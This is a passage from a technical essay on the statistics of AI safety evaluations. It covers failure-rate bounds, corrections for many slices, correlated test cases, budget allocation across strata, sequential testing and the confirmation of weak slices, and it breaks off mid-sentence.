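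They prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too wide in practice. When a slice has no failures, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as Clopper-Pearson. A one-sided Wilson bound puts the failure rate at or below 1% after 268 cases with no failures, but a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass that test 6.8% of the time. For a pass-or-fail safety limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound seems worth the extra 31 cases.

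An upper bound on the failure rate also doesn't show whether the model ever fails. When a test finds no failures, the lower bound is zero, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raising it above zero can take an enormous number of samples if failures are rare.

### Bounds for many slices

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If an evaluator calculates bounds for 16 independent slices, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. To obtain simultaneous bounds, which all hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can divide the 5% among the slices. This is the Bonferroni correction. With K slices, each bound may be wrong with probability 0.05 / K, and the chance that any of them is wrong can't exceed the sum, which is 5%. The slices need not be independent. For clean slices, the equation becomes

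(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 / K

| Slices | Clean cases per slice, limit 1% | Total | Clean cases per slice, limit 0.1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 16 | 574 | 9,184 | 5,766 | 92,256 |
| 112 | 768 | 86,016 | 7,711 | 863,632 |

The rows with 16 and 112 slices match Anthropic's 16 policy areas and their combinations with seven languages. With the correction, n grows with the logarithm of K, so going from 16 slices to 112 adds only a third to the cases each slice needs. Most of the extra cases come from having seven times as many slices to fill. Where slices overlap, one case can count toward several, so the total is smaller than the number of slices times the cases in each.

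An evaluator who only wants a bound on the worst-slice failure rate does not need the correction. The highest uncorrected bound is already a 95% bound on that rate, because it can be too low only if the bound for the truly worst slice is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. A developer who will release a model only if all 16 slices are clean therefore needs 299 cases in each, or 4,784 in all. Each slice needs the full 574 when readers will rely on results for individual slices, for example when 13 slices meet the limit, three do not, and a customer wants to use the model only for the 13.

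Requiring 16 clean slices is very demanding, though. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1% in every slice and the limit is 1%. The next table shows how often this model would pass all 16 slices under different plans, with no Bonferroni correction.

| Cases per slice | Failures allowed per slice | Total cases | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 4,784 | 0.8% |
| 473 | 1 | 7,568 | 25% |
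| 628 | 2 | 10,048 | 66% |
| 773 | 3 | 12,368 | 88% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 16,784 | 99% |

Under all five plans, a model with a bad slice has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the plan with the fewest cases would also reject nearly every model whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit in every slice. With this many slices and a 1% limit, about 800 to 1,000 cases per slice is a more sensible minimum than 299.

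*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. This is true of tests that look for evidence of harm, because the correction requires stronger evidence to call a model more dangerous. But when the correction is applied to upper bounds, it raises each bound, which makes it harder to call a slice safe. An evaluator can therefore correct the bounds in a safety claim and still report the uncorrected results of a search for regressions, as the paper recommends.

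### Correlated cases

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent, but many safety tests contain groups of related cases. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens on social media. It has 16 scenarios, and a simulated user turns each into 10 conversations. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations and they were independent, the upper bound would be 1.9%. But if conversations from the same scenario always passed or failed together, there would be only 16 independent results, and the bound would be 17%.

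The truth usually lies between these extremes. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is zero when two conversations from the same scenario are no more alike in outcome than two from different scenarios, and 1 when they always agree. With m cases in each group, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would estimate the average failure rate as precisely as the actual sample does.

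| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% bound after 160 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 84 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 43 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 16 | 17% |

The bounds in this table come from a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between scenarios. Kaur recommends this model over putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because the design effect describes variance and isn't a count of independent trials. At ρ = 0.3, that shortcut would give a bound of 6.7% instead of 4.3%.

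A slice with no failures gives no information about the correlation ρ, which shows only in how failures cluster. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier model or from a similar slice that did have failures. If neither is available, the evaluator should report both extremes, 1.9% and 17%.

The right bound also depends on what the claim covers. The 1.9% bound on the average failure rate is valid for new conversations generated from the same 16 scenarios, even if the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. But those scenarios are only a small sample of influence operations in general. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for coding tests. Its intervals apply to a fixed set of 880 tasks with five planned runs each, not to tasks outside the set. An evaluator who wants to make the broader claim should generally add scenarios before adding conversations,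 though the best balance depends on how a fixed budget is divided.

**Translations.** Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of 1.88. The design effect is the square of this, about 3.5, so the 2,500 versions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent questions. The implied correlation between versions of the same question is 0.28. If refusals were equally correlated across languages, 100 harmful prompts in seven languages would give 700 cases, but only as much precision as about 260 independent ones. This loss affects a slice that covers one harm category in all languages, but not a slice for a single language, which contains each prompt only once.

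**Repeated samples.** Asking the same question again adds even less once a model's answers are consistent. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, researchers collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. By the same formula, even unlimited answers to those prompts would be equivalent to only 465 (120 / 0.258). *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which ten ratings of the same item by a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

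Sampling several responses per prompt can also make it unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 328 held-out prompts, with five responses sampled for each, the card reported four cases more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the unit is the prompt, the failure rate is 4 / 328, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

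**Variants of one prompt.** In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, questions based on the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. With about 45 questions per rule, the benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions, so its margin of error at 75% accuracy was ±7.5 percentage points instead of ±1.2. Anthropic's harder test may have a milder form of this problem, because Anthropic generated its prompts synthetically and rewrote each in several styles. If the 5,000 prompts in a policy area were 1,000 originals in five styles, and style didn't affect the outcome, the bound for a clean area would be 0.3%, as with 1,000 independent prompts.

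Prompts can be related even when nobody wrote them as variants. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity and finds that treating them as independent overstates the effective sample size of widely used benchmarks. Evaluators should at least record which prompts share an original, template or scenario. They can then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with all the paraphrases of a question. None of these calculations account for mistakes by the grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring variation in graders and their instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in safety and ideology tests.

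### Detecting a difference between two models

Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes more cases than bounding either one. Suppose that the true failure rates in a slice are p₁ and p₂, and each model gets its own set of n independent prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

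prompts for each model. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

If both models answer the same prompts, a paired comparison like the one for matched translations usually needs fewer test cases than an unpaired one. The reduction is largest when the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails. An exact test then needs enough prompts that the less safe model is expected to be the only one to fail on about eight of them.

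| True failure rates | Different prompts, per model | Same prompts, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 5% | about 50 | about 40 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | about 160 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | about 790 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 | about 16,000 |

Kaur gives the figure of 4,670 test cases, and 3,679 for an evaluator who tests only whether the new model is better. At these rates, a test using AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time.

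The first row roughly matches the gap on illegal substances between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. About 50 prompts would usually have revealed it. Halving a 1% failure rate is valuable, but most slices are too small to show it. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, had about 252 cases per model in each condition and could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. That was enough to detect its main effects, which were 21 to 57 points.

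Correlation within groups matters less in these comparisons if both models face the same scenarios, because a hard scenario raises both failure rates and its effect largely cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies its design effect to comparisons between prompts but not between models. Miller gives a sample-size formula for paired tests that also accounts for repeated answers. The open-source library *evalci* (2026) can calculate the power of a planned comparison.

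With enough cases, a statistically significant difference may have no practical importance. On the harder test, Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses 99.28% of the time and Opus 4.6 99.18%. Anthropic reported that the difference was statistically significant, largely because of the sample size, but its reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety. For a small slice, the more common mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence that two models are equally safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how large a difference would matter and then tests whether the data rule it out. If two models both fail 1% of the time, the evaluator needs about 4,900 different prompts per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

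### What a bound assumes

All these bounds assume that the cases are drawn at random from the population the claim is about. Miller makes this explicit by imagining that the questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population". For handwritten prompts, nobody can say exactly what that population is. A policy expert who writes 300 prompts about illegal drugs doesn't sample them from all the requests that users might make. A clean result supports the claim that the model would rarely fail on similar prompts by the same writer. Extending that claim to users' requests is a judgment that the formula can't justify.

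Kaur shows how far wrong this judgment could go in principle. A model might fail only on one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test but most of what users ask. A test of any realistic size could then find no failures even though the model fails most of its users. Kaur also compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, those queries came mostly from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely.

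Evaluators can make the assumption more realistic by drawing cases at random from a defined pool. For one test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had identified as searches for software vulnerabilities. A bound from a random sample of such traffic would apply to requests the probes identify, but not to those they miss.

Adversarial testing differs most from random sampling, because attackers choose each prompt based on the last response. The company Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours and didn't obtain a working end-to-end exploit from that model alone. Applying the rule of three to 6,500 requests would give a meaningless bound of 0.05%, because the requests weren't independent. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one independent unit. With n = 1, the zero-failure formula gives a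 bound of 95%.

A campaign that fails to break a model can still be strong evidence that the model is safe, if the evaluator knows how often such campaigns succeed. In Kaur's example, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. The team is therefore nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe as if it is unsafe (90% against 10%). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To use this argument, the evaluator has to measure the team's success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

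## Dividing a testing budget among slices

At 800 to 1,000 cases per slice, a test with a few dozen slices can easily exceed an evaluator's budget, so some slices must get fewer cases. Evaluators use stratified sampling to control how many each slice gets. They divide the requests into strata and draw a set number of cases at random from each. In a simple random sample, by contrast, a slice that makes up 1% of traffic gets about 1% of the cases.

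Let wₖ now stand for a slice's share of real use, where earlier it was the slice's share of the test. If the evaluator draws nₖ cases from slice k and measures a failure rate p̂ₖ there, the estimate of the overall failure rate is

p̂ = Σ wₖp̂ₖ

and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

√[Σ wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ]

The number of cases sampled from each slice affects the standard error but not the slice weights. The evaluator can therefore sample a rare slice heavily and still estimate the overall rate correctly, as long as every slice has some cases.

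### Four allocations of 10,000 cases

In an invented example, 90% of an assistant's requests are general, 9% are medical and 1% are about illegal drugs. Its true failure rates on these are 0.5%, 2% and 10% respectively, so its overall rate is 0.73%. The evaluator can run at most 10,000 test cases.

Proportional allocation gives each slice a share of the test cases equal to its share of traffic. Equal allocation gives every slice the same number of cases. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, minimizes the standard error of the overall rate. The standard deviation of a single result in slice k, σₖ, is √[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] for pass-or-fail grades. Adding one case to the slice lowers the variance of the overall rate by about wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ². The best split makes this reduction the same in every slice, so nₖ must be proportional to wₖσₖ.

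An evaluator can also try to divide the budget so that every slice's upper bound lies the same distance above its measured rate. To a first approximation, this requires equal standard errors, with nₖ proportional to pₖ(1 − pₖ).

| Allocation | General cases | Medical cases | Drug cases | Standard error, drugs (points) | Standard error, overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.085 |
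| Neyman | about 8,027 | about 1,593 | about 379 | 1.5 | 0.079 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Equal slice errors | 434 | 1,711 | 7,855 | 0.3 | 0.306 |

The allocation that best measures the average failure rate is not the one that best measures the worst slice. With proportional allocation, about one test in 17 would measure a failure rate of 5% or less on drugs, when the true rate is 10%. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate (a proportional test would need about 11,400 cases to match it) but leaves an error of 1.5 percentage points on drugs. Equal allocation reduces that error to 0.5 points, but its overall rate is only as precise as that of a proportional test with 5,700 cases.

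Equalizing the slice errors produces an overall error of 0.306 points, which is too large for most purposes when the rate is 0.73%. The approximation is also inaccurate for general requests, where 434 cases would produce only about two failures. The exact upper bound would then be 1.4%, a full point above the measured rate, while the gap for drugs would be about 0.6 points. Getting equal gaps requires solving for them with the exact formula.

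Less extreme designs do well both on drugs and overall. If the evaluator reserves 1,000 cases for drugs and divides the other 9,000 by Neyman's rule, the standard error is 0.9 points on drugs and 0.081 overall, both lower than under proportional allocation. Even with 2,000 drug cases, the overall error would be about the same as under proportional allocation. The rare slice has so little weight that moving cases to it from the common slice has little effect on the overall error.

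Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, derives a similar compromise from theory for an evaluator who compares two systems, needs an interval for every slice, and adds the weighted intervals to get an overall one. If cases cost the same in every slice, the best allocation is roughly proportional to (wₖσₖ)^(2/3), which would give the drug slice 889 cases. With 16 equally weighted slices, however, adding the intervals produces an overall interval at least four times as wide as one calculated from the pooled results. An evaluator should therefore calculate the overall interval directly from the weighted estimate and use the slice intervals for claims about slices.

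Costs can change the allocation a good deal. If a case in slice k costs cₖ, Neyman's rule becomes nₖ proportional to wₖσₖ/√cₖ. Suppose each drug case costs 25 times as much as an ordinary case because an expert has to write and grade it, and the budget would buy 10,000 ordinary cases. The rule then cuts the drug slice from 379 cases to 66, which raises the slice's standard error to 3.7 points. This allocation is correct if only the overall rate matters. For a worst-slice test, the evaluator should first buy the number of cases that each slice's limit requires, as calculated in the previous section, and apply Neyman's rule only to the remaining money.

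### Reweighting the results

Under equal allocation, the invented assistant would fail on about 417 of the 10,000 cases, an unweighted failure rate of 4.2%, which is nearly six times the true rate of 0.73%. The unweighted rate for the same assistant would be 1.1% under Neyman allocation and 8.2% with equal slice errors. A developer who oversampled a weak slice when testing one release but not the next would therefore appear to have made the model much safer, even if it had not changed.

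Weighting each slice's rate by its share of traffic corrects the overall rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that the weights for human ratings should follow the size of each stratum in the population, regardless of how many labels it received. An equivalent method gives each case a weight of wₖ divided by its slice's share of the test. Under equal allocation, a general request then counts as 2.7 cases, a medical request as 0.27 and a drug request as 0.03.

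The evaluator also needs these case weights when splitting the results in some other way, such as by language. If a third of the Hindi cases concern drugs only because of oversampling, the unweighted failure rate for Hindi is far too high. The failure rate for the drug slice needs no weights, because every case in it had the same chance of selection.

Traffic shares are often unknown, but a developer with access to logs can estimate them with little work. Sorting 1,000 randomly chosen requests into the three slices would add a standard error of only about 0.03 points to the overall rate, which is less than the error from the test itself.

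Outside evaluators usually have no traffic logs. They can publish the slice results and let readers apply their own weights, or they can give a range for the overall failure rate. For example, if drug requests make up between 0.5% and 3% of traffic and medical requests between 5% and 15%, the overall failure rate is between 0.62% and 1.01%. The overall rate is linear in the weights, so its extremes occur at the corners of the set of plausible mixes, and the evaluator only has to check those. Hait shows that if the slice bounds hold simultaneously, the resulting range is valid for every mix in the set without a further correction. To allocate test cases, Hait's method finds the least favourable blend of the candidate mixes and treats it as the real traffic.

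### Learning the allocation from a pilot

Neyman's rule requires failure rates that nobody knows before the test. Evaluators therefore usually run a small pilot in every slice, estimate each σₖ, and divide the remaining cases accordingly. *Position* (2025) describes this two-stage design for deciding how often to repeat each question to a language model.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 304 models on *ReLE*, a Chinese-language benchmark with 207,843 items. For each model, the system first runs 5% of the items in each stratum. It then allocates the rest by Neyman's rule with unit costs, and stops sampling a stratum when its confidence interval is narrower than a set width. This reduced the estimated cost of testing all the models from $69,000 to $20,700. They also ran the full set on 50 of the models, and the rankings from the full and reduced tests had a correlation of 0.96.

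That is a good result for ranking models by general ability, where even commercial models averaged only 69.4 out of 100 and a small pilot contains many wrong answers. It gives weaker support for using the method on rare safety failures. A 5% pilot of the invented test, drawn in proportion to traffic, would contain five drug requests, and there is a 59% chance that none of them fails. If none fails, the estimated σ would be zero, and Neyman's rule would assign no more cases to the worst slice. Fang and colleagues describe needing fewer samples for "stable" models as a benefit, but five cases without a failure are not evidence that a model is stable.

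ReLE's confidence interval offers some protection against testing a stratum too little because it has shown no failures, since the interval's width depends on the number of cases and not on how many failed. In a large stratum, a margin of ±5 points would take about 740 cases even with no failures. A safety evaluator should explicitly set a minimum number of cases per stratum, or take σ from the previous model's results.

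Adding a constant to each estimate also prevents a slice from losing all its cases. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates σ from how consistently a smaller model answers the same questions, then adds 0.75. Since σ can't exceed 0.5 for pass-or-fail results, the method can't sample any stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. It saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It would give the invented drug slice 127 cases, so it does little for the rare slice beyond leaving it some cases.

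### Reusing the pilot results

A pilot that determines the allocation can also bias the final estimate. Suppose a slice has a true failure rate of 10%. The evaluator runs ten pilot cases, stops if none fails, and otherwise runs 90 more and pools all 100. The average estimate over many such tests is 6.9%. It is too low because the additional cases dilute the error when the pilot has too many failures, but no cases are added to correct the error when the pilot has none. Underestimation is the dangerous direction for a safety test because it makes the model appear safer than it is.

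Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the effect by replaying human ratings of 19 question-answering systems, spending a fifth of the budget on the pilot. Pooling the pilot with the later labels produced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of replays, depending on the system.

The simplest remedy is to use the pilot only for planning. The evaluator then draws fresh cases in every slice and calculates the bounds from those alone. The exact formula remains valid because the pilot has already fixed the number of fresh cases. Fixing the relative weights of the pilot and the fresh cases in advance also avoids the bias.

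Liu, Zou and colleagues compared pilot-based quotas with simple proportional sampling in replays covering 19 systems, using two unbiased ways of combining the labels. The quotas gave a more accurate overall average for none of the systems with one method and for one system with the other. A pilot is therefore hard to justify if the only aim is a better average, but easier for a worst-slice test, where it can reveal that a slice needs thousands of cases instead of hundreds.

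### Checking results during the test

Sequential designs also let the evaluator check the results repeatedly, add cases where the answer is uncertain, and stop where it is clear. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid for this because its guarantee applies only when the number of cases is fixed in advance (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Repeated checks give a bad model extra chances to pass, just as extending a failed test did in the previous section.

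A confidence sequence solves this with a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however long the test runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the total permitted error probability δ among the checks, assigning δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after n cases. The margin after n cases is then √[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)].

With δ = 5%, that margin is still 9.5 points after 1,000 cases, even if none fails. The margin does not shrink when the failure rate is low, so the formula is of little use for a limit of 1%. For low failure rates, planning a few checks and using the exact bound at each requires far fewer cases. With checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, the evaluator can allow an error of 5%/3 at each. If no case fails, the bounds are 4.0%, 0.82% and 0.41%. A single check after 1,000 cases would give 0.30%, so the two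 chances to stop early raise the final bound by only 0.11 points.

An evaluator can stop testing a slice once it has failed, with no correction for stopping early. Under the plan that allows five failures in 1,049 cases, a slice fails at the sixth failure. A slice with a true failure rate of 10% would reach that point after about 60 cases on average, leaving about 989 for other slices. But if testing stops there, six divided by the number of cases run tends to overstate the failure rate, so an evaluator who also wants to estimate the rate should finish the planned run.

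*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one rule for both decisions, stopping when the whole interval lies either below or above the limit. If evaluators applied this rule to each slice, the remaining budget would go to the slices still in doubt. Hait shows that confidence sequences remain valid when cases are moved between slices like this, provided that the evaluator chooses the next slice using only past results. Every slice also needs a minimum rate of continued sampling. Otherwise, an unlucky early result can permanently exclude a slice, and its interval never narrows.

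*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the interval around an estimate is as narrow as the user requires, whether or not the result meets a limit. In nine trial settings, with a target width of 5 points for a 97% interval, the tool would have removed 57% to 97% of the roughly 2,000 planned runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average.

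An interval 5 points wide can't show that a failure rate is below 1%. As a safeguard, when a score is below 1%, the tool keeps sampling until the interval is five times narrower than usual. This safeguard applies only near zero, so a safety evaluator should score an unsafe response as 1 and a safe one as 0. With the opposite coding, it would not apply to a model that is safe 99.5% of the time. Pilditch also notes that the method guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage. In one simulation, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. A final claim that a failure rate is below a limit should therefore rest on an exact bound from a number of cases fixed in advance.

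More elaborate schemes aren't always worth the effort. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no allocation can make up for too small a total budget.

### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

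If an evaluator only wants to find serious failures, it makes sense to concentrate heavily on suspicious cases. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 824 recorded runs of an airline booking agent in 70 scenarios. They scored the impact of a failure from 1 for a read-only lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. Their program estimates how likely the agent is to fail in each scenario and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. Before each run, it draws a plausible failure probability for every scenario, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product.

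With a budget of 50 runs, the program reached 86% of the highest possible impact total, compared with 25% for uniform sampling. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. A second failure in the same scenario counts as much as a failure in a new one, so the total doesn't show how many different problems the program found. Because the program keeps returning to scenarios where the agent has failed, the share of its runs that failed is almost useless for estimating how often the agent fails in general. The evaluator needs a separate random sample for that.

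### New cases or repeated runs

Within a slice, the evaluator must also divide the budget between new prompts and repeated runs of the same prompts. Cheng and colleagues studied this for their fixed set of 880 coding tasks with five recorded runs each. Their design uses one output for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random, for a total of 1,100. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the unexamined runs probably wouldn't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower.

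This interval was narrower than the one from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Reaching an average width of 4 points took a median of 1,100 outputs instead of 1,760. The advantage mostly disappeared in longer tests. The interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions for agents given up to two attempts, and in 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. The authors warn against reading such efficiency gains as safety guarantees. As with the influence-operation scenarios, a claim about requests in general still needs new prompts.

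### Finding cases for rare slices

Allocating 1,000 test cases to drugs is useful only if the evaluator can obtain them. When drug requests make up 1% of traffic, the evaluator has to read about 100,000 randomly sampled requests to find 1,000 about drugs.

Filtering the logs with a classifier reduces the number of requests a reviewer has to read. If the classifier flags 80% of drug requests and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, about 29% of flagged requests concern drugs, and the reviewer has to read roughly 3,500 of them to collect 1,000. But the classifier misses 20% of drug requests, and these may well be the most disguised. If the model fails on 5% of the drug requests that the classifier catches and 30% of those it misses, the true failure rate is 10%, but a test that uses only flagged requests will measure 5%.

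Sampling some unflagged requests as a separate stratum would correct this in principle, but 1,000 of them would contain only about two on drugs. That is enough to reveal a very poor filter but not to measure the failure rate on the drug requests it misses. Two filters that work differently, such as a keyword search and a language model, will usually miss fewer requests together than either does alone.

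Generating prompts with a language model is cheaper and works for requests that hardly anyone has made yet. But the prompts tend to be similar, and some will not be harmful in the intended way. Fang and colleagues produced about a third of ReLE by changing the values in existing academic problems, then checked every new problem with mathematical software and had experts review 10% of them. No such software exists for harmful requests, so people have to do more of the checking.

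Commissioning experts to write test cases costs the most per case and suits slices where writing a plausible request takes specialist knowledge. ReLE includes items written by 56 domain experts on subjects such as dental diagnosis. Expert writers may be the only source of realistic prompts about weapons or cyberattacks.

Reweighting cannot turn generated or commissioned prompts into a random sample of traffic. Multiplying their failure rate by the slice's 1% share to compute an overall rate assumes that users' drug requests are about as hard to handle as the written ones. It is best to keep logged and written prompts in separate strata. If both are available and their failure rates differ widely, the overall rate should use the logged prompts, and the written ones should stay in the table as a separate slice.

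## Ruling out chance and grading errors

The slice with the highest failure rate may be the model's real weak point, but it may also contain an unlucky set of cases, or the grader may have been harsher there. The evaluator has to check for chance and grading errors separately, because running more cases reduces chance error but does not reduce grader bias.

### The highest of many failure rates

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% in each of 20 slices, and the evaluator runs 100 cases per slice. Each slice has about a 5.1% chance of showing five or more failures, so about 65% of such tests (1 − 0.949²⁰) will have at least one slice with a measured failure rate of 5% or more. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 5.0%, two and a half times the true rate, even though no slice is weaker than the others.

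Each slice's rate is an unbiased estimate on its own, but selecting the highest one introduces bias because it tends to come from a slice whose rate was overestimated by chance. Larger slices reduce this bias. With 1,000 cases in each, the highest rate would average about 2.9%.

The easiest remedy is to report a confidence interval for each slice. The exact 95% interval for five failures in 100 cases runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so a reader can see that the true rate might be 2%. Intervals alone are not enough when there are many slices. In 27% of these tests, at least one slice would have six or more failures, and the interval for six failures is 2.2% to 12.6%, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

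A better remedy is to retest the worst slices on new cases that played no part in selecting them. If the evaluator runs 500 new cases and treats 17 or more failures as confirmation, a slice with a 2% failure rate has only about a 3% chance of being wrongly confirmed, and a slice with a 5% rate has about the same chance of being wrongly cleared. The evaluator should use only the new cases to judge the slice, because pooling them with the original cases would bring back part of the selection bias. For example, five failures in the first 100 cases and two in a second 100 give a pooled rate of 3.5%, when the true rate is 2%.

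Retesting more than one slice is also worthwhile. If one of the 20 slices had a true failure rate of 5% and the others 2%, the bad slice would have the single highest observed rate in only 41% of tests. Retesting every slice with at least four failures would include it 74% of the time, but would also include about three ordinary slices.

The evaluator can also correct for the number of slices by using simultaneous intervals, like the bounds described earlier. With 20 slices of 100 cases, a slice needs eight failures before its interval excludes 2%, and chance alone would produce such a slice in about 2% of tests. But a slice with a true rate of 5% would reach eight failures only 13% of the time. The correction makes false alarms rare but misses most real problems of this size, so an evaluator who can collect fresh cases should usually do so.

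### Testing patterns found by a search

An evaluator who lists 20 slices in advance at least knows how many comparisons to correct for. Slice search methods try far more combinations, and some of these will look terrible by chance. Repantis and colleagues designed a procedure called JANUS to decide which of the patterns deserve a place in a report. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and divide the graded cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
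2. In the discovery set, calculate each property's "lift", which is the error rate of cases with the property minus the error rate of cases without it.
3. Create decoys. Each decoy is a copy of a randomly chosen property whose yes/no labels the program has shuffled among the cases. The group sizes and the errors stay the same, so any lift that a decoy shows is due to chance.
4. Choose a threshold for the size of the lift. If R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys reach the threshold, then about (L/K) × D real properties would have reached it by chance, and the estimated share of false findings is (L/K) × D / R. Use the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%.
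5. Recalculate the lift of each surviving property in the holdout set. Report the property only if both groups have enough cases, the lift has the same sign as before, and it is at least ten percentage points.

For example, suppose six of ten properties and four of 200 decoys have lifts of at least 25 points. About 10 × 4/200 = 0.2 properties would reach that lift by chance, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.2 / 6, or about 3%.

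Repantis and colleagues first tried this on the table-lookup test they had built with known difficulties. The procedure confirmed six patterns. Five involved the long chain of lookups, so they describe one weakness in five ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65.0% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. This difference was 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set, so even a real pattern looked stronger in the data used to select it. The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the necessary rows came late in the tables.

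The procedure tested 7 properties on one public benchmark and 41 on another, and confirmed none of them. This is only weak evidence that the errors had no pattern, because the procedure often misses real differences. In simulations with the same numbers of cases, it confirmed a property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55% less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the test.

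Repantis and colleagues also measured false reports by shuffling the errors, which removes every real pattern. JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of these runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard alternative, did so in 1.4% to 1.6% of runs with the same holdout check. For each property, this procedure calculates the probability p that chance would produce a lift at least as large as the one observed. It sorts these values from lowest to highest, finds the last position r at which p is no more than 0.10 × r / L, and selects the first r properties. On the real results, it selected the same six patterns as JANUS and none on the benchmarks.

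An evaluator might as well use the standard procedure, since using decoys revealed nothing extra. The holdout set is worth keeping, but its ten-point minimum would be too high for most safety tests. A model that fails on 1% of requests overall and 8% in one slice has a serious weakness in that slice, and the rule would discard that finding.

### Partial pooling

Retesting costs money, and some slices have no more cases to draw on. Statisticians often deal with small groups through partial pooling, in which a hierarchical model estimates each group's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. In a simple version, the estimate for a slice is

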